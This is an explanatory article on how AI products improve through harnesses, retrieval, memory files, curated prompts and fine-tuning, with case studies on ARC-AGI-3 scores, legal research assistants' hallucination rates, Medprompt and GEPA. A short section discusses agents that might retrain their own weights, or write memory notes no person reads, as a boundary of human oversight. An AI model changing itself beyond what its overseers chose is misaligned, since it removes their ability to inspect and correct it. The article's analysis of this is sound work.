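# How deployed AI systems improve through retrieval, memory files, curated instructions and fine-tuning run by people

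## How a system can improve while its model stays the same

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Training sets the numbers inside it, called *weights*, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Products built on these models can still change. Editors add documents to the collection that a legal research tool searches. A coding assistant keeps notes on a project and loads them in later sessions. Developers rewrite the instructions that open every conversation, and occasionally they train the model further and release the result. Some of these changes make a product better and others make it worse, and it can be hard to tell which.

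### One model in two scaffolds

NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when it ran inside AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), NVIDIA's agent system. Without AVO, Opus 5 scored about 30%. An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search or a code runner. Its *scaffold*, or harness, is the software and text around the model, including prompts, tools, memory and control flow. AVO's scaffold keeps a persistent memory of earlier attempts and their results, and a supervisor process redirects the agent when it keeps repeating itself. NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up code for graphics chips, where it worked on one problem for seven days and produced 40 successive versions. For the benchmark, NVIDIA connected the same agent to a new task interface.

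The 30% and 100% figures do not measure how much the system around the model improved its results.

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, explains the scoring in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the level earns (*h*/*a*)², with a cap on the credit for beating the human. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels earn nothing. A system that finished every level with 1.8 times the human number of actions would score roughly 30%, so a low score can reflect extra actions as well as unfinished levels.

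The bigger problem is that the two scores come from different games. AVO scored 100% on the 25 public environments, which have 183 levels. The 30.16% baseline is a verified score from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and ARC Prize runs its verified tests on a semi-private set of 55 other environments. It is unclear which score this difference favors, because the technical report describes the public games as easier by design, while ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. But anyone can study the public games in advance. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves, and it keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard.

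The model also ran at a different reasoning setting in the two tests. NVIDIA acknowledges most of this in the body of its post, where it warns against treating the gap as a measure of AVO's contribution and says the experiment did not isolate the effect of memory. Opus 5 also achieved similar results with other scaffolds, so whatever helped it probably wasn't unique to AVO. VISTA, a harness from which NVIDIA borrowed parts of its task interface, finished the same 183 levels in 7,542 actions, compared with AVO's 6,624. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a near-perfect score with an open-source toolkit.

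*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, offers a better-matched comparison. ARC Prize ran one OpenAI model, Astra, on the same semi-private games and at the same levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward notes the model selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compresses long conversations. At high effort, Astra scored 54.8% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter, and the adapter run cost less than half as much ($18,817 against $40,705). At maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. ARC Prize runs each test once, so a difference of a point or two means little, but a 45-point difference on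 the same games is large enough to matter.

That result is good evidence that a harness can matter as much as a generation of model progress. It is weaker evidence about which part of the harness caused the difference, since the harnesses differ in at least two ways. Harnesses also do not help on every task. *ARC-AGI-3* describes earlier trials in which a harness from Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that specially engineered harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. Astra's scores on games held back from the public suggest that this was too pessimistic, at least for harnesses that mostly manage the model's context.

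### What an answer depends on

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are often words or parts of words. The *context* is all the text the model receives for one answer: the developer's instructions, any documents or notes, the conversation so far and the latest request. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation with the longer text.

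Write *x* for the request, *c* for the rest of the context, θ for the weights and *y* for the answer. The answer is then a random draw from

p(y | x, c; θ)

which reads as "the probability of *y*, given *x* and *c*, for a model with weights θ". Spelled out token by token, it is a product:

p(y | x, c; θ) = p(y₁ | x, c; θ) × p(y₂ | x, c, y₁; θ) × p(y₃ | x, c, y₁, y₂; θ) × …

For a given request, then, there are only two places to put an improvement. Either *c* changes or θ does.

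Changing *c* can have large effects. Suppose an accountant pastes in ten invoices with the codes her firm assigned them, then an eleventh without a code. The model will often code it by the firm's scheme, although nobody trained it on that scheme. This is called *in-context learning*, because the context changes the model's behaviour while the weights stay fixed. The change lasts only while the examples remain in the context, so the model loses the skill if she opens a new conversation without them. A product that seems to remember has software that stores text and puts it back into *c* when the next conversation starts.

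Agents fit the same notation, with many draws in place of one. Each action produces something (a search result, an error message, a new frame of the game) that becomes part of the context for the next draw. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, formalise the loop. At step *t* the agent has an observation *o*ₜ, a task *Q* and a memory store *M*ₜ. A retrieval step selects what bears on the moment,

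mₜ = R(Mₜ, oₜ, Q)

and the agent acts on the selection: aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q). Afterwards one operation extracts candidate memories from what happened, and another merges them into the store, resolving conflicts and discarding what seems useless. The retrieved text *m*ₜ is a part of *c*. The store *M* can grow for months on a disk while θ, inside π, never moves. Much of what AVO adds is machinery for deciding what *c* should hold at each step.

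A scaffold can also sample several answers from the model and keep the best or most common one. This uses more computation per question and often helps, but it stores nothing, so on its own it gives no reason to expect answers to improve from one month to the next.

Changing *c* or θ can also make a system worse. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for developers from September 2025, describes "context rot": as the number of tokens grows, models recall any given part of the context less accurately. One cause is that the model relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs. A longer memory or a fuller rulebook can therefore make answers worse, and the guide recommends looking for the smallest set of tokens that gets the desired behaviour. Training θ on new material tends to make the network lose some of what it could do before, a problem known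 as catastrophic forgetting. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why most work on adapting agents now leaves the model frozen and builds memory around it. The paper adds that a frozen model cannot adjust to a fundamental shift in its data, however good its notes are.

### Four kinds of update

Three common kinds of update work on *c* and one works on θ.

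In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software searches a document store for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's context before it answers. If a court overturns a ruling, a publisher can add the new judgment to the store, and the model can use it to answer questions even though it wasn't in the training data.

A *memory file* is a text file that an agent writes in one session and can read in later ones. For example, the agent might record that a certain test fails unless the database is running, which could save an hour in a later session. Anthropic's guide describes an agent playing Pokémon that kept maps, tallies and notes on which attacks worked against which opponents. When the agent's context filled up and the software cleared it, the agent read its notes and kept playing.

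People usually write the curated examples and instructions. These include the developer's standing prompt, worked examples, *context files* such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that give a coding agent information about a project at the start of each session, and *skills*, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when they are relevant to a task. Anthropic recommends starting with a minimal prompt and adding to it to address failures found in testing.

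*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes a released model's weights. People choose the examples or the reward, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to fit them.

| Update | What changes | Who writes it | When it takes effect | Can a person read it? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document store | *c* | Publishers, staff or users who maintain the collection | At the next search after indexing | Yes | Remove or correct the document and refresh the index |
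| Memory files | *c* | Usually the model, sometimes the user | When the agent next loads the file | Yes, if the product shows the file | Edit or delete the note, and any later notes that repeat it |
| Examples and instructions | *c* | Developers and users, sometimes with a model's help | At the next session or request | Yes | Restore the previous version |
| Fine-tuning | θ | Staff choose data and goals; the training procedure sets the numbers | After training, testing and release | The data, yes; the weights, not in any useful sense | Put the old weights back |

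The last column doesn't show that fine-tuning is harder to undo in part than a prompt. A developer can delete a single sentence from a prompt, but removing one unwanted effect of a fine-tuning run generally means withdrawing the whole run, including its good effects, or training again, which may break something else. On the other hand, fine-tuning takes up no room in the context, and a well-tuned model doesn't need repeated instructions.

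People cannot always read what has changed in *c*. The reasoning state that the Provider Adapter preserved for Astra counts as context in the formula, because it shapes the next answer without changing the weights. But ARC Prize calls it "opaque", and an outsider could learn little from it about what the model had carried over from one move to the next. Context is readable when the product's designers choose to store it as plain text where people can look at it.

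### Where human control ends

All four kinds of update leave people in charge, though to different degrees. A developer or user decides what the system keeps, or the model writes notes that people can inspect. The model does not retrain itself on its own judgement. Dorovatas and colleagues propose an agent that would retrain itself, using quiet periods to replay its stored experience and distil it into the core model under control policies that are either designed or learned. If the agent learned those policies, it could change its own weights based on lessons that no person had chosen.

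Several existing methods come close to the boundary. Some playbooks of instructions grow as a model edits them after each batch of tasks. Models write skills for other agents to load, GitHub's Copilot stores its own observations about a codebase, and a process revises Claude's memory files between sessions. In each case the result is text that a person could read, but the model chooses the words, and on a busy project perhaps nobody reads them. ChatGPT's personal memory also raises the question of how much the user can see and correct. Cursor, a code editor, comes close for a different reason, because its maker retrains its models at short intervals, which changes the weights themselves. People stay in control there because staff set the training signal and decide what to release.

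### With and without

Whether an update improved anything is a separate question from how it works. The basic test is to compare the system with an identical one that lacks the addition. For an addition *d* to the context, and a score *s* for each answer, the gain is

gain = average of s(y) with (x, c + d; θ) − average of s(y) with (x, c; θ)

over the same set of requests. For fine-tuning, *c* stays put and the new weights θ′ replace θ on one side. Because each answer is a random draw, a single run on each side can mislead, and a careful tester repeats the runs. The tester also has to hold the rest still: the same model version, tools, reasoning effort and budget.

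The figures that companies publish often don't isolate the effect of adding documents or memory. A change in a product's scores between March and September will reflect those additions, but also a new model that the vendor quietly introduced over the summer, a different mix of questions, and users who have learned what to ask. Testers also need to include tasks that the update was not meant to affect. A prompt that improves tax answers may make arithmetic worse, and a test set made only of tax questions won't reveal this *regression*, a loss of quality on something the system used to do well.

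Measuring how much an agent has learned from its own past work starts with a *reset baseline*, which wipes the stored memory before each task but keeps the machinery for using it. Any difference between this baseline and the same system with its memory intact comes from what the system retained. Switching off the whole scaffold would remove both the memory and the machinery, so it couldn't separate their effects. For AVO, the test would run Opus 5 in the same scaffold on the same games at the same reasoning effort, once with its memory intact and once with the memory wiped before each game. NVIDIA's post reports no such test.

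## Retrieval in legal research tools

Courts issue judgments every working day, and some occasionally overturn older ones, so the collection behind a legal research tool needs constant updating. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Since late 2023, both have sold AI assistants that search the publisher's own collection before answering.

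The publishers also claimed that retrieval would prevent invented cases. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a database that now lists over 2,000 rulings from around the world that deal with material invented by AI. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested the two companies' assistants and found that each gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of questions.

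### From question to cited answer

Most of the work happens before a user asks a question. Software splits each document into passages, since a whole judgment is too long to compare usefully with a one-line question. Where it splits the text matters, because a subsection that exempts employers with "fewer than four workers" means little without the section above it and the statute's definition of "employer". STARA, a research tool that Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tracks a statute's hierarchy when splitting it and attaches the relevant definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each passage.

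An *embedding model* then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Its developers have trained it so that texts on related subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The index stores the vector beside the passage, usually with details such as the court and the date. When a question comes in, the same model turns it into a vector *q*, and the software ranks every passage vector *v* by cosine similarity:

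cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Two vectors in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. With two-entry vectors and a question at (0.6, 0.8), a passage at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and rank above one at (1, 0), which would score 0.6. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries. Nearly all current systems scale them to length 1, so only the multiplication and addition are needed.

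This is fast because the software computes the passage vectors in advance, but it means the vectors can't reflect the question. Many systems therefore add a *reranker*, a model that reads the question together with each of the top candidates and scores the pair. Reranking is slower, so systems use it only on a shortlist. Many also run a keyword search, which is good at finding section numbers and party names.

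The software then puts the best few passages into the context, with their sources and an instruction to answer from them and cite them. The model generates text as it always does. This is the standard method, and the publishers may depart from it. LexisNexis has said that every prompt passes at least five "crucial checkpoints", but neither company has published much technical detail.

Patrick Lewis and colleagues, who named retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, wrote it as a sum over passages *z*:

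p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the probability that the retriever assigns to a passage given the question *x*. The second is the probability of the answer *y* given the question and that passage. In practice the sum covers only a few top-ranked passages, each weighted by its apparent relevance. Most current products put the passages into one context together and so don't compute this sum literally, but it still helps show that a system can fail either in finding the passage or in using it.

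Some made-up numbers show how the two combine. Say the system finds the right passage for 85% of questions, answers correctly 95% of the time when it has the passage, and manages 30% without it. Then

accuracy = 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.8075 + 0.045 = 0.8525

or about 85%. Of the wrong answers, 10.5 percentage points come from missing passages and 4.25 from misreading the right one. Perfect reading would raise accuracy only to 89.5%, while perfect retrieval would raise it to 95%.

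The correct answers that the system gives without the passage add 4.5 points to its accuracy, but they are less useful than they look, because the model has answered from its training and any source it cites is probably the wrong one. A more cautious system would decline to answer whenever the passage was missing. It would be right 80.75% of the time and wrong 4.25% of the time. Most lawyers would surely prefer that, even though its accuracy score would be lower.

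### Updating the index when a court overrules a case

Under *Arturo D.*, police in California could search a car for identity documents when the driver failed to produce any. The state's Supreme Court overturned that rule in 2019 in *People v. Lopez*. If a publisher offers an AI assistant, its index would have to include both the old rule and the decision that overturned it.

Adding *Lopez* is simple. Software splits the judgment, computes the vectors and writes them to the index, and the next search can find it.

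*Arturo D.* needs a replacement record. Editors attach a warning to a case like this instead of deleting it, because lawyers still look up old cases and a judgment can be bad law on one point and good law on another. Westlaw's citation service, KeyCite, puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. But the words of the judgment haven't changed, so its passages keep the same vectors and will still rank near the top for a question about searching cars. The flag helps only if the software uses it to drop the passage, move it down the ranking or print a warning beside it in the context.

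Withdrawal suits a document that should not be in the collection, such as an opinion the court has retracted. The software has to delete every passage taken from it and any saved summary or answer based on those passages. If the publisher has kept earlier versions, it can undo any of these changes. Changing the embedding model is a much bigger job because vectors from two models aren't comparable, so the software must recompute the whole index.

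Even a well-kept index can return an overturned rule, because documents other than the overturned case repeat it. The 2024 preprint by Magesh and colleagues describes an answer in which Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *Lopez*, the case that overturned it. In a trial question before the main test, the same product applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The product cited a different case that described *Casey*'s rule and had not itself been overturned, so deleting *Casey* from the index would not have prevented the error.

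Westlaw's assistant repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing any case for them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations in a second pass and suppressed those to cases marked with red flags. If they are right, this safeguard hid evidence of the error without correcting it.

A statutory rule can also expire while remaining in the code. Michigan's code still contains a formula for unemployment benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. STARA found it and counted it as one of the state's methods, and the benchmark's prompt didn't specify whether expired rules should count.

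*LawCompass* (2026) presents a legal research system built from several agents. It lists as a limitation that the system's local database may be slow to include new cases and regulations.

### The 2024 products

Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, which kept them from choosing questions they already knew the tools would get wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, for instance because a court had overturned a precedent. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

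Between March and May 2024, the team ran the questions through Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and GPT-4 with no documents to search. People graded the answers, and an additional grader who rechecked 48 of them agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

The definition of *hallucination* explains much of the result. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained any false information, or if it cited a source that did not support the claim or did not apply. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The vendors used the word more narrowly. LexisNexis promised that its links would lead to real documents, but Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

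By the broader definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions and gave accurate, supported answers to 65%. AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% and was accurate on 42%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on roughly one question in six but was accurate on only about 20%, because 62% of its answers were incomplete. It searches only practice guides written by the company's lawyers, so the answer often wasn't in its collection.

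These rates don't estimate how often a lawyer would encounter an error in everyday use, because the team deliberately chose hard questions. Longer answers also had more chances to fail, since one false statement was enough to fail an answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. But direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's, so part of their advantage came from answering less often. The comparison only roughly tests the effect of retrieval, because the products differ from GPT-4 in other ways. AI-Assisted Research, for example, appears to run on GPT-4 but also has its own prompts and software.

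### Missing passages, wrong authorities and unsupported claims

The products showed users the retrieved documents, so Magesh and colleagues could compare these documents with the answers and infer what had gone wrong.

| Contributing cause, as a share of each product's hallucinations | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
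| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

One answer can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%. The team couldn't see exactly which passages the model had received, so some of these labels must be guesses.

A *missing passage* error occurs when the search doesn't find the source that would answer the question. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated idea with a similar name. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The real issue was negligence, which a person would have worked out before searching.

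A *wrong authority* is a real document that doesn't govern the question, perhaps because it comes from another jurisdiction or a court has overruled it. Lexis+ AI cited a case on tax court deadlines when asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule. Text similarity is little help in telling the right authority from the wrong one, since the two may use almost the same words.

The third failure is a *citation that does not support the claim*, even though the source is real and relevant. Westlaw's assistant cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. In another answer, it said a court had recognized players' property rights in a virtual world, when the court was only describing what the defendant had announced. Better search would not fix this problem, which is mostly the model misreading its sources. The table suggests that LexisNexis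 had more to gain from improving its search, and Westlaw from improving how the model used the results.

Unsupported claims are also harder to catch than invented cases, because checking them means reading the cited case, not just looking up its number. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) cites a tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. Demir also mentions filings that a federal court examined in October 2026. Their writer had relied on Westlaw's AI for some propositions and admitted not checking them.

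*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that testers should grade the link between each claim and its authority, including the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. That seems right, though it makes testing slow and expensive because someone has to read the cases.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The publishers have replaced much of what Magesh and colleagues tested. LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel that August, according to LLRX, a legal research site. Thomson Reuters (2026) now also promotes its own language model, Thomson. The 2024 error rates are therefore weak evidence of how accurate these newer products are.

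Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, reported results more favourable to AI products. It compared four of them with practising lawyers on 200 questions of American law that large firms had helped to write. Graders scored the answers for accuracy, sources and presentation without knowing who had written them. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers, who could use any research tool except generative AI, scored 69%. Some of that gap may be because the lawyers tended to write short answers, which left out points that the grading scheme expected.

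ChatGPT with web search and the specialist legal products were both about 80% accurate. The specialist products scored six points higher on average for citing good authority. ChatGPT scored higher on sources in only one category, questions that needed the most recent information. Vals AI notes that legal products often search only their own databases, while ChatGPT searches the open web. ChatGPT's lead in that category fits the worry about slow updates, but it is one category in one test.

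Those results don't include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. The specialists were Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, all smaller companies. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. At least one participant is also a customer of Vals AI. The scores are probably a fair picture of products whose makers agreed to publish them.

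Afane and colleagues tested research tools from the two big legal publishers on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the fifty states. They took the correct answers from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor had spent more than six months compiling. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with the 50% that answering yes to every question would have scored.

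Westlaw's tool produced far too many false positives, 596 in all, and tended to treat provisions on a related topic as if they answered the question. For example, it treated child-support deductions as authority to recover food stamp debts. Lexis+ AI had the opposite problem, finding only 29% of the provisions it should have. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the testers had to cut most of the explanation they gave the other systems.

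STARA scored 83%, then 92% after the team checked its apparent mistakes and found that the government lawyers had missed 135 provisions. Some members of the team had also built STARA, and the team corrected only STARA's score, so the 92% is not comparable with the publishers' figures. The 83% is comparable, and its lead of at least 19 points is hard to dismiss.

Demir tested what models do when the right authority is missing. Each test item gave a passage from a judgment that cites a case and asked the model to choose what the cited case had held. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir removed the correct holding, so the right choice was "none". Six general-purpose language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Most were small models and nearly all ran at their lowest reasoning setting other than off, so a legal product built on a stronger model might do much better. The most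 cautious model in the study, which returns probabilities instead of text, picked a holding in 30% of the items where the right choice was "none". It also wrongly declined 26% of the questions that did have an answer.

The rise from Westlaw's 42% in 2024 to its 58% in 2026 isn't evidence of progress, because the tests have almost nothing in common. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that studies of legal AI appear slowly and that each covers particular tools on particular tasks. None of the tests here ran the same product before and after a change to its index, so they can't show how much the daily updates contribute.

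### A limit on searching with one vector

Some retrieval failures are built into the method. A search with one vector per passage can only return the passages nearest to the question's vector, and there may be no question vector whose nearest neighbours are exactly the passages a lawyer needs. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this.

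Suppose an index holds *n* passages as vectors of *d* numbers, all of length 1, and suppose that for every possible set of *k* passages some query ranks exactly those *k* on top. Require also that each of them beats every other passage by at least 2γ in similarity. Then the number of such sets, written C(n, k), must satisfy

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The proof compares any two different sets. Each contains a passage that the other lacks, so their two queries must rank that pair of passages in opposite orders, each by a clear margin. The query vectors must therefore be at least 2γ apart. Each set needs its own query vector, and only a limited number of vectors fit into *d* dimensions at that spacing.

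With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, embeddings of a million passages need at least 12 dimensions to retrieve every possible pair, 425 for every set of 100 and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Web-scale search engines often use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. The theorem alone therefore doesn't prevent a search from finding one or two cases. It starts to matter for questions with many answers, such as a request for every decision that accepts one doctrine and rejects another. Even then, no law library needs every possible set, and the theorem doesn't cover searches that may miss a few items.

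Real embedding models fall well short of the limit the theorem sets. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of what invented people like. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a certain thing, and exactly two descriptions match. The embedding models found fewer than 20% of the matches even when they could return 100 results. BM25, a standard keyword method, came close to a perfect score.

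On a version with only 46 descriptions, the best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the matches in its top two results. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read all 46 at once and answered all 1,000 queries correctly. Since 12 dimensions are enough to represent this version, the dimension limit can't fully explain the embedding model's poor result, and Weller and colleagues suspect the embedding models have other weaknesses.

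Keyword search, by contrast, struggles when the wording changes. When the researchers replaced the words in the 46 descriptions with synonyms, BM25's score fell by 89% and one leading embedding model's fell by 39%. This matters in law because the fifty state legislatures can describe the same rule in different words. It is a good reason to run both kinds of search and pass the results to a reranker.

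### Searching more than once

The theorem applies to a single search. An agent can search, read the results, search again with different words, and keep everything it finds. In principle, a search can retrieve any one passage, because a query vector equal to that passage's vector scores 1 against it and less against any passage with a different vector. Fifty searches could therefore gather any fifty passages, one at a time, however few dimensions the index has.

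In practice, an agent searches by writing words and cannot choose a vector directly, so it has to know roughly what it is looking for. It can search for each of the fifty states by name, but has no obvious search for judges who have quietly ignored a precedent. In the made-up example above, a second search that succeeded independently of the first would raise the chance of finding the passage from 85% to 97.75%, and accuracy from 85% to 93.5%. Real searches don't fail independently, because the agent may repeat the same wrong idea in new words, and no search will find a judgment that isn't in the index yet.

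Legal publishers have moved in this direction. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes CoCounsel's Deep Research as planning its own research, and lists Protégé as a product that uses several agents. None of the tests above measured Deep Research. Thomson Reuters' *From authority to insight* reports that the company's specialists grade its answers against model responses. This is a sensible way to catch regressions, but outsiders would need to run their own test to know how often Deep Research errs.

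The closest independent evidence, from Afane and colleagues, is indirect. They asked Lexis+ AI the same 24 questions twice, once as part of a survey of all states and once in groups of three states. Half of the answers changed, and accuracy was higher with the groups of three (83%, compared with 66%). Narrower requests seem to have helped, but the sample was small, and the team found little overall difference between the two modes elsewhere.

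STARA goes further and mostly does without ranking. It can narrow a state's code with a keyword filter, and a language model then checks each remaining provision, so none is dropped for ranking too low. Most of its 69 misses seem to come from the filter or from rules that exist only in regulations, which it didn't search. But one question across all fifty states takes about 3.3 hours, or 50 minutes with four tasks running in parallel, while the publishers advertise the same survey in minutes. *LawCompass* likewise reports that splitting a question into subtasks adds delay and cost.

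More searching mainly helps with missing passages. It could also help with wrong authorities, if the agent checks how later courts treated each case before relying on it. It helps much less when the model misreads a case, and retrieving more documents gives the model more to misread. A separate check on each citation may help more with misreading. When Demir accepted the best language model's answer only if a second, much cheaper model chose the same one, the number of wrong citations fell by half, but a person had to review the answers when the two models disagreed.

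## Curated examples and edited prompts: from Medprompt to evolving playbooks

The vector search that finds a judgment for a legal question can also find solved problems that resemble a new one. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) used it this way to improve GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions without medical fine-tuning. They call their method Medprompt. Later methods rely less on examples and more on written instructions, which a model drafts and revises based on its own failures.

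### Medprompt

Medprompt starts from practice questions with known answers. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each one and picks an answer. If the answer is right, the software stores the question, the reasoning and the question's vector. Otherwise, it throws the question away. This filter still lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

When a new question arrives, the software computes its vector, finds the five stored questions with the highest cosine similarity, and puts them in the context with their reasoning and answers. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time because it tends to favor options in certain positions. The software returns the most common answer.

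On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 90.2% with Medprompt and 81.4% with five fixed examples. Med-PaLM 2, a Google model fine-tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5%. Medprompt also used fewer model calls than Med-PaLM 2's most elaborate method, which made 44 per question. These results show that a general model with well-chosen context could overtake a specialist one. They don't cleanly compare prompting with fine-tuning, because the two systems use different underlying models and the team did not fine-tune GPT-4.

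The team also added the parts one at a time to see what each contributed. Written-out reasoning added 3.4 points, while examples and shuffled voting each added 2.2. These figures are approximate because they depend on the order in which the team added the parts. In a separate test with five fixed examples and no voting, reasoning written by GPT-4 led to a score of 86.9%, compared with 83.8% for reasoning written by clinicians.

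Trying many prompts on the same questions risks finding one that works only on those questions. The Medprompt team therefore set aside a random 20% of each benchmark and didn't look at it until the end. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on these held-out questions and 90.6% on the rest, so there was no sign of overfitting.

### Worked examples and reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) found in *From Medprompt to o1* that it scored 96.0% on MedQA with no examples, and that adding five examples lowered its score. Across all the medical benchmarks, the examples lowered scores on average, while voting over several answers still helped on every one. The model might have seen MedQA questions in training, so the team also tested it on Japan's medical licensing exam from February 2024, which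 took place after its training data ended. On that exam o1-preview scored 98.2%, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

Tests from 2025 gave similar results. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* concludes that worked examples mainly show strong models what format to use and don't improve their reasoning, though they may help weaker models. *From Harm to Help* reports that long worked solutions made five open reasoning models worse at competition mathematics and hard science questions, even when the solutions were relevant to the problem. Those models were small, with at most 32 billion weights, and none of these tests covers the frontier models of 2026.

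What has lost value, I think it is fair to infer, is showing a model how to reason. 

Examples still help when they contain information that the model lacks and cannot work out by reasoning, such as the invoice codes a particular accounting firm uses. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, from 54% to 90% by putting records of earlier tasks into its context.

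### GEPA: editing a prompt after reading its failures

Examples take up a lot of context, and a short instruction can sometimes do the same work. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automate the writing of such instructions. A developer supplies a starting prompt, a set of tasks and a way to score the results. The software divides the tasks into a feedback set and a validation set, and then repeats this loop:

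1. It runs a prompt on a small batch of feedback tasks and records the reasoning, tool calls, scores and error messages.
2. A model reads the record and rewrites the prompt to address what went wrong.
3. The software runs the new prompt on the same batch and discards it unless the average score has risen.
4. If the prompt survives, the software adds it to a pool, notes which prompt it came from, and scores it on every validation task.
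5. The software picks a prompt from the pool to edit next.

When the budget runs out, the software returns the prompt with the best validation average.

A search that always edits the best prompt so far tends to get stuck, so GEPA keeps any prompt that does best on at least one validation task, unless another prompt makes it redundant. Suppose there are four tasks. Prompt A solves the first three, B solves only the fourth, and C solves the first two. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every task and better on one. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each does best. B has a poor average, but it may contain the one instruction needed for the fourth task. On four benchmarks with a small open model, Qwen3 8B, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best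 prompt.

One of the starting prompts was only an instruction to write a search query from a question and a summary of the first search. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice on finding what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, the query should name the region.

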